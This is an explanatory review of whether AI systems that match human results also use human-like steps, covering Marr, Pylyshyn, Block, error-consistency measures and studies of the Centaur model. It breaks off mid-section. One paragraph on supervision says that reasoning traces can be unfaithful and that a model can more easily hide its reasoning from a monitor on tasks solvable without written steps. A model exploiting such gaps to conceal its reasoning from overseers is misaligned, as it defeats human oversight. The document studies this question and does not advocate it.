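# Whether AI agents that reach human-level outcomes also use human-like problem-solving steps

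## What it means to solve a problem in the same way

An AI system and a person can do equally well on a task but approach it differently. For example, two people might add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and both get 5,050. One keeps a running total (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on) through ninety-nine additions. The other notices that the numbers form fifty pairs that each add up to 101, such as 1 and 100 or 2 and 99, and multiplies 50 by 101. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have several ways of finding out whether an AI system and a person approached a task differently.

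Nobody could tell from the total, 5,050, which person used which method. But if both are asked to sum the numbers from 1 to 1,000, the person adding term by term needs 999 additions, about ten times as many as before, while the person pairing numbers multiplies 500 by 1,001 and takes hardly any longer. Their mistakes also differ. Someone who adds 1 to 100 term by term and skips 57 gets 4,993. Someone who pairs is more likely to get 10,100 by forgetting that a hundred numbers make only fifty pairs, or to leave out the unpaired middle number when the list runs to 101.

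The psychologist Michael Dawson points out in LibreTexts' *Algorithms from Artifacts* that, in principle, infinitely many procedures can produce the same answers. Psychologists who cannot look inside a device therefore have to infer its procedure from its solving times, its errors and any intermediate results it produces. If a calculator takes slightly longer to compute 9 × 2 than 9 × 1, and 9 × 3 takes longer again by the same amount, it may well be multiplying by repeated addition.

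The method also works on people. Dawson (2022), in *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, describes an experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1969. Participants memorised a short list, then saw a single item and reported as fast as they could whether the list contained it. If people stop searching when they find the item, they check only half the list on average when the answer is "yes", so "yes" times should rise half as steeply as "no" times as the list grows. Sternberg found that both rose at the same rate, and concluded that people scan the whole list every time. Accuracy could not distinguish the two kinds of search, because both give the right answer on every trial. The inference depends on which procedures the investigator considered, since some other search might produce the same slopes.

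Researchers can learn a lot about how people solve a problem from errors alone. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the philosopher and psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn cites studies of children's subtraction that used neither timings nor spoken commentary. To explain what looked like random silly mistakes, the researchers had to postulate many very detailed rules and sub-procedures.

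Solvers show an *outcome match* when they get equally good results on a task, whatever steps they took. They show a *process match* when they reach those results by the same steps, described at a stated level of detail.

### The same steps, at what level of detail?

We can't say whether two people took the same steps to solve a problem until we specify how finely to describe a step. Suppose one person adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another forms pairs that each sum to 101, counts the pairs, and multiplies. They did the same thing if the description is "added up the numbers", but not if it is "formed pairs, counted them, multiplied". A third person who forms the same pairs but adds 101 fifty times shares a plan with the second person, yet carries out a long series of additions like the first.

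Pylyshyn takes up two warnings about how finely to divide a solution into steps. They come from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied problem solving by having people think out loud. If the steps are too coarse, the real problem solving happens inside one of them and the description misses it. If they are too fine, each step looks arbitrary because the reason for it lies in a plan several levels up. For example, a record of pencil strokes would show that someone wrote the digits 1, 0, 1, but not why. Pylyshyn also argues that no description of a mental process is neutral, because every procedure presupposes a set of operations that the solver can carry out directly.

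Whether an AI system appears to solve problems as people do can depend on the level at which their steps are compared. In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared recordings of eight sighted people and an AI system on the same thirty desktop tasks. One of their measures scores, out of 100, how far two recordings share the same runs of one to three steps. For single operations such as clicks and keypresses, the system's similarity to the people was 42.8, against 86.2 for the people among themselves. For methods, such as opening or editing a document, the figures were 73.5 and 76.8. The system was therefore almost as similar to the people as they were to one another in its methods, but much less similar in its operations. Broader labels alone don't seem to explain the system's higher score for methods, because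 they should also have raised the people's similarity to one another, which fell.

A description can be so general that it removes every difference between tasks. Centaur is a language model that researchers trained further on human choices from 160 psychology experiments. In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) describe Centaur as reading a stretch of text and producing the most probable next piece. Under that description, all 160 experiments are the same task, and Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur lacks the generality its makers see in it. Their conclusion depends heavily on the level of description they chose. A chess program and a payroll program also follow the same procedure if they are described only as a processor fetching and executing instructions.

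### Marr's levels and Pylyshyn's two kinds of equivalence

The most widely used scheme for separating such descriptions comes from David Marr, who worked on vision. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) listed four levels. Marr's 1982 book *Vision* has three, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI.

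The *computational* level concerns what a system computes. In the summing example, this is the total of a list and the rules any total must obey. One rule is that the order of the items doesn't matter, so the second person can add 100 straight after 1. The *algorithmic* level concerns the procedure, which is either keeping a running total or forming pairs and multiplying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* defines an algorithm as an explicit step-by-step procedure. The *implementation* level concerns the physical system that carries out the procedure, here a brain with a pencil. Marr's own example was a cash register. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarises its three levels as the theory of addition, the procedure of adding the smallest digits first and carrying, and the wires and transistors.

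Pylyshyn draws a related distinction. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. The two summers qualify if they agree on every list, not just this one. This is stricter than an outcome match, since two students can both score 80% on a test and get different questions wrong. Two systems are *strongly equivalent* if they give the same outputs by the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Two people who both form pairs and multiply column by column from the same memorised tables would be good candidates. A computer program that also forms pairs but multiplies in binary would not be strongly equivalent to them. Strong equivalence therefore requires processes to match down to the operations a system does not build out of simpler ones, which Pylyshyn calls its functional architecture.

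The three requirements are easy to separate in electrical circuits, because their parts can be inspected. In *Mind Body World*, Dawson (2013) describes a switching circuit that Claude Shannon designed in 1938 with twenty components and then simplified to fourteen. The two versions behave identically and use the same kinds of parts, but arrange them differently. Dawson then imagines two circuits with the same arrangement of logical operations. One uses a purpose-built device for each operation, while the other builds each operation from simpler parts, so the circuits share an algorithm but differ in architecture. The physical material can vary too. In the 1870s Thomas Edison replaced the electromagnet in a telegraph relay with a rotating chalk drum, and the new relay fitted exactly where the old one had been.

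Tests that look only at outputs can establish weak equivalence at most. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed such a test, which would count a machine as intelligent if a judge could not tell its conversation from a person's. Dawson illustrates how such tests can mislead with ELIZA, a 1960s program that fitted incoming sentences into templates and returned them in the manner of a therapist. Some people who talked with ELIZA were hard to convince that it was not human, though its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, never meant it as a model of understanding.

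Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, consider Pylyshyn's standard for strong equivalence too strict for comparing brains with computers. They rename it "hard equivalence" and use "strong equivalence" for a looser match on seven features of how a solver works, so readers need to check which meaning a writer is using.

### Models, agents and the records they leave

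A *language model* is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. An *agent* is a language model that acts over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a code editor. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a division of labour. An agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the scaffold, so the same model may approach a task differently in another scaffold.

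Trajectories and reasoning traces are easy to confuse. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of a person's or agent's actions and the resulting states of the screen or tools. A *reasoning trace* is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. If an agent has to add the numbers from 1 to 100, its reasoning trace might describe the pairing trick while its trajectory shows a short program that adds the numbers one by one. Neither record contains the computation inside the network. Researchers call a reasoning trace *faithful* to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Richardson and colleagues regard reasoning traces as partial and unreliable records at best.

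### Why it matters how the answer came about

One reason to care is that procedures that give the same results today can give different results on the next task. If the two people adding numbers are given the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100, the running total still works, but the pairing trick fails because 1 and 100 make 101 while 4 and 81 make 85. Ku and colleagues describe real tests in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. For a person who counts one by one, 29 is if anything slightly easier. The researchers had predicted this kind of trouble from the model's training. They reasoned that a system built to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, and 30 appears more often than 29.

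Other people ask because they want to use models in place of human participants, which is cheaper than recruiting them. How good a match they need depends on what they want to learn. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared simulated customers with real ones in a test of a shopping assistant. The agents matched people's final decisions to buy or not to buy with a score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. But the average distance between their sequences of actions was 0.89, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means nothing in common. Such agents might still be useful for forecasting sales, but a designer would learn very little from them about where customers get lost. In psychology studies, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated participants sometimes reproduce the direction of a human effect and are much less reliable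 on its size. A quarter of its individual tests showed almost complete agreement with the human result, and nearly a third showed almost none.

How an agent solves a problem also matters for supervision, because a person or model overseeing it often has only the trajectory, the reasoning trace, and expectations about what trouble looks like drawn from human colleagues. According to Richardson and colleagues, a model has difficulty hiding its reasoning from such a monitor when the task is too hard to solve without written intermediate steps, though even then the trace can omit some influences on the answer. Similarly, security defences that assume a human attacker's habits may not hold against an attacker that lacks them.

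Researchers have gone after the question with several kinds of evidence, which differ in what they observe:

- Philosophical argument observes nothing new. It works out what a match in results could establish about a match in steps.
- Studies of prediction compare a model's choices and errors, and sometimes its effort, with those of people on the same items.
- Controlled experiments can look past the score to *process measures*, numbers computed from how behaviour unfolds, such as how often a player repeats a choice after winning. With measures of this kind Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, could tell people from agents even where the two performed equally well.
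- Comparisons of written reasoning set models' traces beside transcripts of people thinking aloud. The human record has gaps of its own: Pylyshyn warned that speakers leave steps out and supply rationalisations afterwards.
- Measurements inside models record *representations*, the patterns of internal activity by which a model encodes an item or idea. Researchers can compare these with recordings from brains.
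- Recordings of people and agents on the same job, from office work to security testing, capture trajectories. They show what each did and in what order, and leave the reasons to inference.

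## Whether matching results can show matching process

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two solvers can work in different ways even if they would give the same answers to any question anyone might ask.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Block was attacking a definition of intelligence, drawn from Turing's test, as simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever someone types. His counterexample is a machine that stores a very long list of conversations. The list is finite because a person can type only so much in an hour and English has a finite number of typable words. Block imagines a large team of programmers writing down every hour-long conversation two people could type in which the second speaker makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might ask themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

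Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up replies in a stored list of conversations. When a judge types a first sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. After the judge replies, it searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences and types out a fourth. It can continue for an hour without giving a foolish reply, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any wit in its replies came from the programmers. If they had a theory of a particular person, such as Aunt Bertha, that was good enough to predict exactly what she would say, the machine could also match her replies while only searching and copying.

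Block allows that a solver can be intelligent without working as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology works on quite different principles. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. So finding that an AI system solves problems by unfamiliar steps does not by itself settle whether it thinks. Block counts the lookup machine as unintelligent because its processing is so simple, but he admits that he can't say exactly what richer processing would have to include.

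### What the size of the list changes

The usual reply to Block is that no such machine could exist. Block himself estimates how many conversations are possible. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, a figure he calls utterly arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes how critics of the philosopher John Searle, who had used a related thought experiment, developed this reply. They argued that a program small enough to exist could not store all its answers, so to explain how it conversed, we would have to suppose that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason.

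Block answers that he is attacking a definition, so he needs only a machine that is logically possible. He adds that people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might need only a much shorter list and some of ELIZA's tricks. Finally, anyone who repairs the definition by requiring the machine to avoid an explosive search has added a condition on its internal process, which is the concession Block wanted.

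Block also gives an example that doesn't depend on an impossible list. A man called Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so both face grandmaster-level play from someone who may not understand the game. One of Block's colleagues told him the story was true.

Weak equivalence, even when complete, therefore does not guarantee that two solvers share a process. The argument is no reason to think that any actual system works by lookup, and the size of the list required is a good reason to think that a system with wide conversational ability does not. But size rules out only enormous procedures. Keeping a running total and forming pairs are both compact ways to add the numbers from 1 to 100, so we could not tell from a memory limit which one somebody used.

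Language models are not lookup machines in Block's sense. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that they memorise some passages word for word but also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and that their capacity to memorise is limited. A stored table can't go beyond its entries. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 and so has no answer for 13 × 12. A more serious suspicion is that models combine memorised examples that resemble the question. Millière and Buckner think it has some support, because small changes in a task's wording or structure can make a model's performance collapse.

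Even a single network can reach the same answers in two different ways. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 + 5 = 2. Early in training, the network memorised the sums it was given. Later it developed a general algorithm, and then it discarded the memorised answers. Anyone who tested it only on the training sums would have seen correct answers before and after the change. They would have needed to try new sums or look inside the network to notice the difference.

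Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give evidence from inside a system. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) argues that researchers have to examine brains to find their computational architecture, because behavioural benchmarks alone can't reveal it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, have the reverse concern about language models. They consider it too fragile to match internal features or circuits to everyday categories such as beliefs and desires, and want such work grounded in behaviour. The two positions are partly compatible. In the clock-arithmetic case, testing the network on new sums could show that it had changed, but researchers would have to examine its insides to find out what it had changed to.

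### A looser standard than Pylyshyn's

A stricter standard than matching answers is Pylyshyn's strong equivalence, which requires two systems to use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues think this is "too demanding" for comparing brains with computers. They argue that a language model trained on text is unlikely to run the same algorithm as a brain, and that it doesn't have to, since part of the value of having different kinds of intelligence is that they work differently.

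Their "strong" grade therefore falls between weak equivalence and Pylyshyn's standard, which they call "hard". The strong grade requires a match on seven features of how a solver works, regardless of the mechanism that produces each one. Elsewhere in this report, "strong" has Pylyshyn's stricter meaning.

The seven features belong to one cycle, in which a solver tries something, meets resistance, rethinks the problem and tries again. Richardson and colleagues coded nine kinds of agentic system, from the prompting methods of 2022 and 2023 to recent coding agents and "AI scientists", which automate parts of research. They judged whether each system carries out each feature, only displays it (its output looks as if the feature were present), or does neither.

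| Feature | What the solver does | Coding of the nine kinds of system |
|---|---|---|
| Generative trial and revision | Makes many attempts and improves them through failure | All nine carry it out, though reasoning models do so only on harder tasks |
| Temporal extension | Comes back to the work on separate occasions and builds on earlier passes | All nine only display it |
| Engagement with uncertainty | Notices badly posed problems and holds off from a confident answer | All nine only display it |
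| Feedback with the medium | Changes course when the material resists, as when a proof won't go through | Seven carry it out; reasoning models without tools and groups of debating models do neither |
| Value-laden framing | Judges which problems and moves are worth pursuing | AI scientists display it; the other eight do neither |
| Social and dialogical accountability | Answers to other people and reconsiders when they object | Four display it; five do neither |
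| Formative dimension | Becomes a different practitioner through doing the work | Three display it; six do neither |

On this coding, current systems carry out only two of the seven features. That count depends largely on the distinction between carrying out a feature and only displaying it. An agent that reads its notes from an earlier session only displays temporal extension, because the notes, not the agent, carry the earlier work forward. Models that debate one another only display accountability, because their answers change mainly through agreement and the arguments have little effect.

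These are the researchers' own judgements, based on published work about each kind of system. They ran no tests but propose some, which they call process audits. An audit would give people and machines the same task and score the record of their work on the seven features. For example, a solver might get a question that lacks the information needed for a single answer, to see whether it notices. Or it might retry an old problem without its stored notes, to see whether the earlier attempt changed its approach. People would do this weeks or months later.

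The audits are needed partly because the coding doesn't cover people, who might show fewer of the features on short, assigned tasks than the comparison assumes. For example, an employee who is told to fix a fault also gets the goal from somebody else, and adding up the numbers from 1 to 100 doesn't make anyone a different practitioner.

The features are also too broad to distinguish many procedures. Richardson and colleagues find the same cycle of trial and revision in a honeybee swarm choosing a nest site as in human problem solving. The person who keeps a running total and the person who forms pairs could easily score the same on all seven features. A match would therefore show only a very coarse similarity, although a clear mismatch would still be informative. The objection to Pylyshyn's standard is mainly a reason for engineers not to adopt it as a goal. If someone wants to know whether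 a particular model uses the algorithm that people use, the model's failure to meet the standard may simply mean that it doesn't.

### Holding a model to a stricter standard

Orr and colleagues apply Pylyshyn's standard to Centaur, the model trained on human choices from 160 psychology experiments. They imagine a being called Zenon's demon, after Pylyshyn's first name, that can describe any solver's task without error, including the instructions, the solver's goal and the procedure the solver uses. The demon then compares its descriptions for the experiments two at a time. Orr and colleagues argue that it would find the descriptions identical in all 12,720 pairs.

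Centaur continues a piece of text in every experiment. When people repeatedly choose among four options whose payoffs drift over time, they are trying to win points, whereas Orr and colleagues describe Centaur as reading a story about a participant and guessing how it continues.

This last observation is a good one. Before comparing the steps two solvers take, we should check that they were given the same task, and predicting a gambler's next choice is a different task from gambling. The claim that all the experiments are identical is weaker because it depends on the demon's very coarse description. That description leaves out what happens inside the network, where any difference between how Centaur handles gambling and how it handles memory would have to arise.

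Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy. It is the argument that because a model learned by predicting the next word, it only predicts words and so can't be reasoning. Orr and colleagues don't make quite this argument, and they accept that Centaur may become very good at predicting people. But the description they rely on would be the same whether or not the network reasoned.

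Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, start their criticism of Centaur from a different point, the distinction between functional models, which reproduce a result, and structural models, whose internal workings also correspond to those of the natural system. An aeroplane flies, but by means too different from a bird's to explain how birds fly. A completely structural model of a cat would have to be a cat, so the paper treats the distinction as a continuum.

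Their main charge is the *ascription fallacy*, a term they take from earlier work. It means treating human-level behaviour as evidence of human-like computation, and then explaining the machine's output with the theory that explains the person's. They argue that Centaur makes this mistake easy because its makers trained it to agree with human choices, so that agreement is unsurprising whatever computation it uses.

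Da Pelo and colleagues also try to measure how structural a model is. They use a game in which players choose one of two rockets. Each rocket usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time, and the player then chooses an alien there who may give them treasure. People seem to mix two strategies: repeating choices that led to treasure, and planning with a mental map of where each rocket tends to go. The researchers derived four requirements from theories of how people play: learning from each outcome, planning with the map, holding information in memory between the choice and the outcome, and having limited memory capacity.

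They judged that Centaur meets only the requirement about holding information, so it scored 0.17 out of 1 for structure, compared with 0.96 for matching human performance. Its total score, which also includes breadth, was 0.42 and stayed between 0.32 and 0.51 when they varied the weights by 30%.

The stable total suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the weights, but it doesn't show that the requirements are right. The requirements come from a theory of how people play, so a low structural score shows that Centaur differs from people only if that theory is right. A model based on the theory predicted new participants' choices somewhat less well than Centaur did (an average error of 0.59, against 0.51 for Centaur). The theory could still be right about the mechanism, but Da Pelo and colleagues also scored planning as absent because Centaur produces its answer in a single pass with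 no explicit map of the rockets' routes. They didn't search the network for an implicit map.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether models without Centaur's special training could predict the players' choices about as well. They gave five language models information about the game's rewards and found average errors of 0.54 to 0.58, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. When they withheld the reward information for the current round, the errors of the two models they report rose to 0.67 and 0.69. Much of the fit therefore came from information the researchers had supplied, so the low errors do not clearly show that a good fit requires no human-like process. The researchers also estimated these models' probabilities differently from Centaur's, and say the comparison should be read as descriptive.

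### When similar behaviour counts as evidence

Similar behaviour is still some evidence of a similar process, despite these arguments. Solvers that face the same constraints may end up with similar solutions, much as anything that flies has to obey the laws of aerodynamics. Ku and colleagues argue that we can predict some of a system's properties from the problem that shaped it.

One of Ku and colleagues' examples is keeping track of several objects at once. If a solver represents a red square and a blue circle by combining reusable features (red, blue, square, circle) and handles both objects together, it risks combining the features wrongly. People sometimes misremember such a pair as including a red circle. AI models that process images make similar mistakes, and make more of them when the objects' features are easier to confuse. Ku and colleagues infer that people and these models both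 use reusable features and process several objects in parallel. Shared errors of this kind are better evidence of a shared process than shared successes are, because a solver that handled the objects one at a time should largely avoid these errors.

Shared constraints seldom leave only one possibility, though. Ku and colleagues point out that bird species flap and soar in different ways, although they all face the same aerodynamics.

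Shared training data can also make systems converge, but the evidence here is harder to interpret. People judge two notes as less similar the further apart they are in pitch, except that similarity rises again when the notes are an octave apart. Ku and colleagues report the same pattern in GPT-3, an early language model. GPT-3 was trained without audio, but its training text was written by people who had heard sounds. The model and people may therefore organise pitch in similar ways, although they learned to do so in very different ways.

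The case for a shared process gets stronger as results match under more conditions, because each match rules out procedures that would have behaved differently. Someone adding a list of numbers can get the right answer by keeping a running total or by adding the numbers in pairs, but their solving times and mistakes can each be evidence against one of these methods. Other procedures will always fit the results, but they have to be increasingly contrived as more results match.

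Bayes' rule shows how much each observation should count. It combines the probability we gave a hypothesis beforehand with how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false:

P(same | evidence) = P(same) × P(evidence | same) ÷ [P(same) × P(evidence | same) + P(different) × P(evidence | different)]

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is equally likely to use the same process as a person, at some stated level of detail, or a different one. Its probability of answering correctly is 0.9 if the process is the same and 0.8 if it is different. After a correct answer, the probability that the process is the same rises from 50% to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or 53%. The increase is small because most competent procedures would produce the correct answer.

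Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of making a distinctively human error if it uses the same process as people, and a 0.05 probability if it uses a different one. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, seeing the error raises the probability of a shared process to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.025), or 92%. One such error is much stronger evidence than one right answer, because few other procedures would lead to it.

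The 0.05 may be too low. If the model learned from text in which people make this same error, it might reproduce the error by a different process. Raising the 0.05 to 0.4 to allow for that lowers the result from 92% to 60%. Da Pelo and colleagues' criticism of Centaur is right on this point, because training a model to agree with people makes its agreement weaker evidence about process.

The starting probability also matters. If Richardson and colleagues are right that a brain and a language model are unlikely to share an algorithm, a starting probability of 50% would be very generous for Pylyshyn's strong equivalence between them. Starting from 1%, the same human error (with the original 0.6 and 0.05) raises the probability only to 11%. A match in the broad stages of a job might deserve a much higher starting probability, so one error could reasonably persuade someone that the stages match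 but leave them doubtful that the algorithms do.

We also can't make up for weak evidence simply by collecting more of it, because correct answers aren't independent. A different procedure that gets one sum right will usually get the next one right too. If the answers were independent, twenty of them would raise the probability from 50% to 91%, but the actual increase is smaller. Block's machine is the extreme case. If it gives every reply with the same probability as Aunt Bertha would, the two likelihoods are always equal, and no amount of conversation changes the odds.

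Results can also be evidence against a shared process. McCoy and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. Someone who replaced each letter by rule should do about equally well on both, so the gap is strong evidence that GPT-4 was not reliably following that procedure.

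## Predicting human choices, errors and effort

If two students with the same test score work by the same steps, they should tend to get the same questions wrong. Researchers can check whether models and people share errors in this way by comparing their results on each question.

### Getting the same questions wrong

Some overlap in mistakes is down to chance. If two students each get 80% of the questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. They therefore agree, in the sense of being right together or wrong together, on 68%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called *error consistency* that discounts this chance agreement. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's ratings:

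kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the students agree on 70% of the questions, kappa is 0.02 ÷ 0.32, or 0.06, which is barely above chance. If they agree on 90%, kappa is 0.22 ÷ 0.32, or 0.69. Their scores are 80% in both cases. A kappa of 1 would mean that they got exactly the same questions right.

Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with image-recognition networks. Both sorted the same pictures into sixteen categories, such as car, dog and chair. One set of pictures combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another. On these pictures, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331, while ResNet-50, a standard network, averaged 0.068 with people. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, did no better (0.066), but its errors closely matched ResNet-50's (0.711). The researchers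 concluded that people and the networks very likely used different strategies, and that the networks' strategies were fairly similar.

Geirhos and colleagues note that different algorithms can produce the same output, so a high kappa is weaker evidence of a shared strategy than a low kappa is of different strategies. Kappa also treats all wrong answers alike. If two people add the numbers from 1 to 100 and one gets 4,993 while the other gets 10,100, kappa counts them as agreeing, although their mistakes suggest different methods.

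Even a low kappa can mislead when one solver is much better than the other. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that a gap in accuracy limits how high kappa can be. When the pictures were plain silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time on average and the networks 54%. A person and a network with those scores cannot have a kappa above 0.56, even if the network fails on every picture the person gets wrong. Kappa is always zero if exactly one solver makes no mistakes, so a model with a perfect score would get zero even when compared with a person who uses the same method and occasionally slips.

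Klein and colleagues suggest choosing items that people get right about half the time. At that accuracy, a kappa of 0.3 is what we would see if the model copied the person's result (right or wrong) on 30% of the items and was right or wrong independently on the rest. They also warn that the measure is noisy, with a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. When they reanalysed earlier comparisons, the gap between people and networks remained, but many of the reported differences between networks were not statistically significant.

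### What Centaur can predict

Researchers can measure error consistency only on questions with right answers, and many psychology experiments have none. For example, preferring a safe £5 to a gamble on £12 is not a mistake. In these experiments, researchers can instead measure how well a model predicts each choice.

Centaur is the best-known attempt to predict human choices across many experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it from Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model. They rewrote 160 experiments as text, with each transcript covering one participant's whole session. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged, added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original total, and trained these only on the parts of the text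 that recorded participants' responses.

Binz and colleagues scored the model's predictions using the probability it had given to each choice people actually made. They averaged the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so lower scores are better. A model that always gave the person's choice a probability of 100% would score 0, and one that always gave each of two options a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

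The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing and also tested Centaur on experiments it had not been trained on. They compared it with the original Llama and, where one existed, a specialised model that psychologists had developed for that kind of task.

| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
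| The story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure (three options instead of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject (logic questions based on a law-school admission test) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a new participant made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

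Some of Centaur's other wins are less impressive than they look. In the three-option game, the specialised model scored 0.98, close to the 1.10 expected from guessing evenly among the options. Binz and colleagues had fitted that model to a two-option game. On the logic questions, Centaur typically gave people's answers a probability of only 19%, compared with 15% for Llama. It had learned something that carried over to a new subject, but it still didn't predict most of what people did there.

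Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play some games, feeding its own choices back to it. In one two-option game it averaged 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8, and it resembled people on some process measures too. Its internal activity also predicted brain recordings better than Llama's did.

In an earlier study, volunteers who watched simple games could predict human players' moves but struggled to predict those of an artificial player whose moves had matching statistics. Centaur later showed the same pattern, with 64% accuracy for people and 35% for the artificial player. Marcel Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must therefore have picked up on something important for human cognition. That is probably true in some sense, but a system trained on millions of human choices and no artificial ones should predict people better, whatever method it used.

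A good predictor can also help psychologists work out how people make decisions, even if nobody knows how the predictor works. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated them positively. The experts differed in reliability. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. Binz and colleagues turned this rule into a mathematical model, which had a misfit score of 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. They then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, the misfit score fell to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

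### Changing the instructions

Centaur has an advantage over the specialised models because it predicts each choice from everything the participant has done so far, so it can pick up that person's habits. The specialised models used a single set of parameters for everyone. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's lead came from patterns in the sequence of people's choices. Centaur beat the specialised models even when the text described no task, but on some other tasks it did worse than them once the researchers removed the earlier choices.

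Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a related test on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. In one of them, participants learn which kinds of tree grow well in each of two gardens, and press one key to plant a tree or another to reject it. Liu and Ding altered the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw and did.
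- They removed everything except the participant's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, whatever the rest of the text said.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced. It beat them on two of the four when it had only the earlier choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. For example, it could exploit a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate choices.

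However, Centaur did significantly worse in all three conditions than it did with the original text, so it did make some use of what Liu and Ding removed. It is also unclear whether a human-like solver should fail without instructions. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) gave people the kinds of odd instructions that researchers had used to test language models. Like the models, people ignored irrelevant instructions and did well on the underlying task. But people followed deliberately misleading instructions, while the models did not.

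The order to answer "J" therefore looks like the most informative of Liu and Ding's tests, but Centaur could have understood the order and still predicted other keys. The text after the order described a participant who often pressed other keys, so a forecaster could reasonably conclude that the participant was ignoring it. A real participant who had received the order should have pressed J. The test is good evidence that Centaur was not responding to the instructions as a participant would, which matters if researchers want to use it in place of participants. It is weaker evidence that Centaur did not understand the instructions.

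Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's makers had not responded to questions about Liu and Ding's findings by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the tests had not refuted the broader programme, since they covered only four tasks and Centaur did best with the original text. But he thought the tests had shifted the burden of proof.

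Another way to test whether a model responds to meaning is to change a word or two. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small edits that changed the meaning of thirty short descriptions of moral or immoral acts. For instance, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him". A total of 374 people rated either the original or the edited versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four language models rated both.

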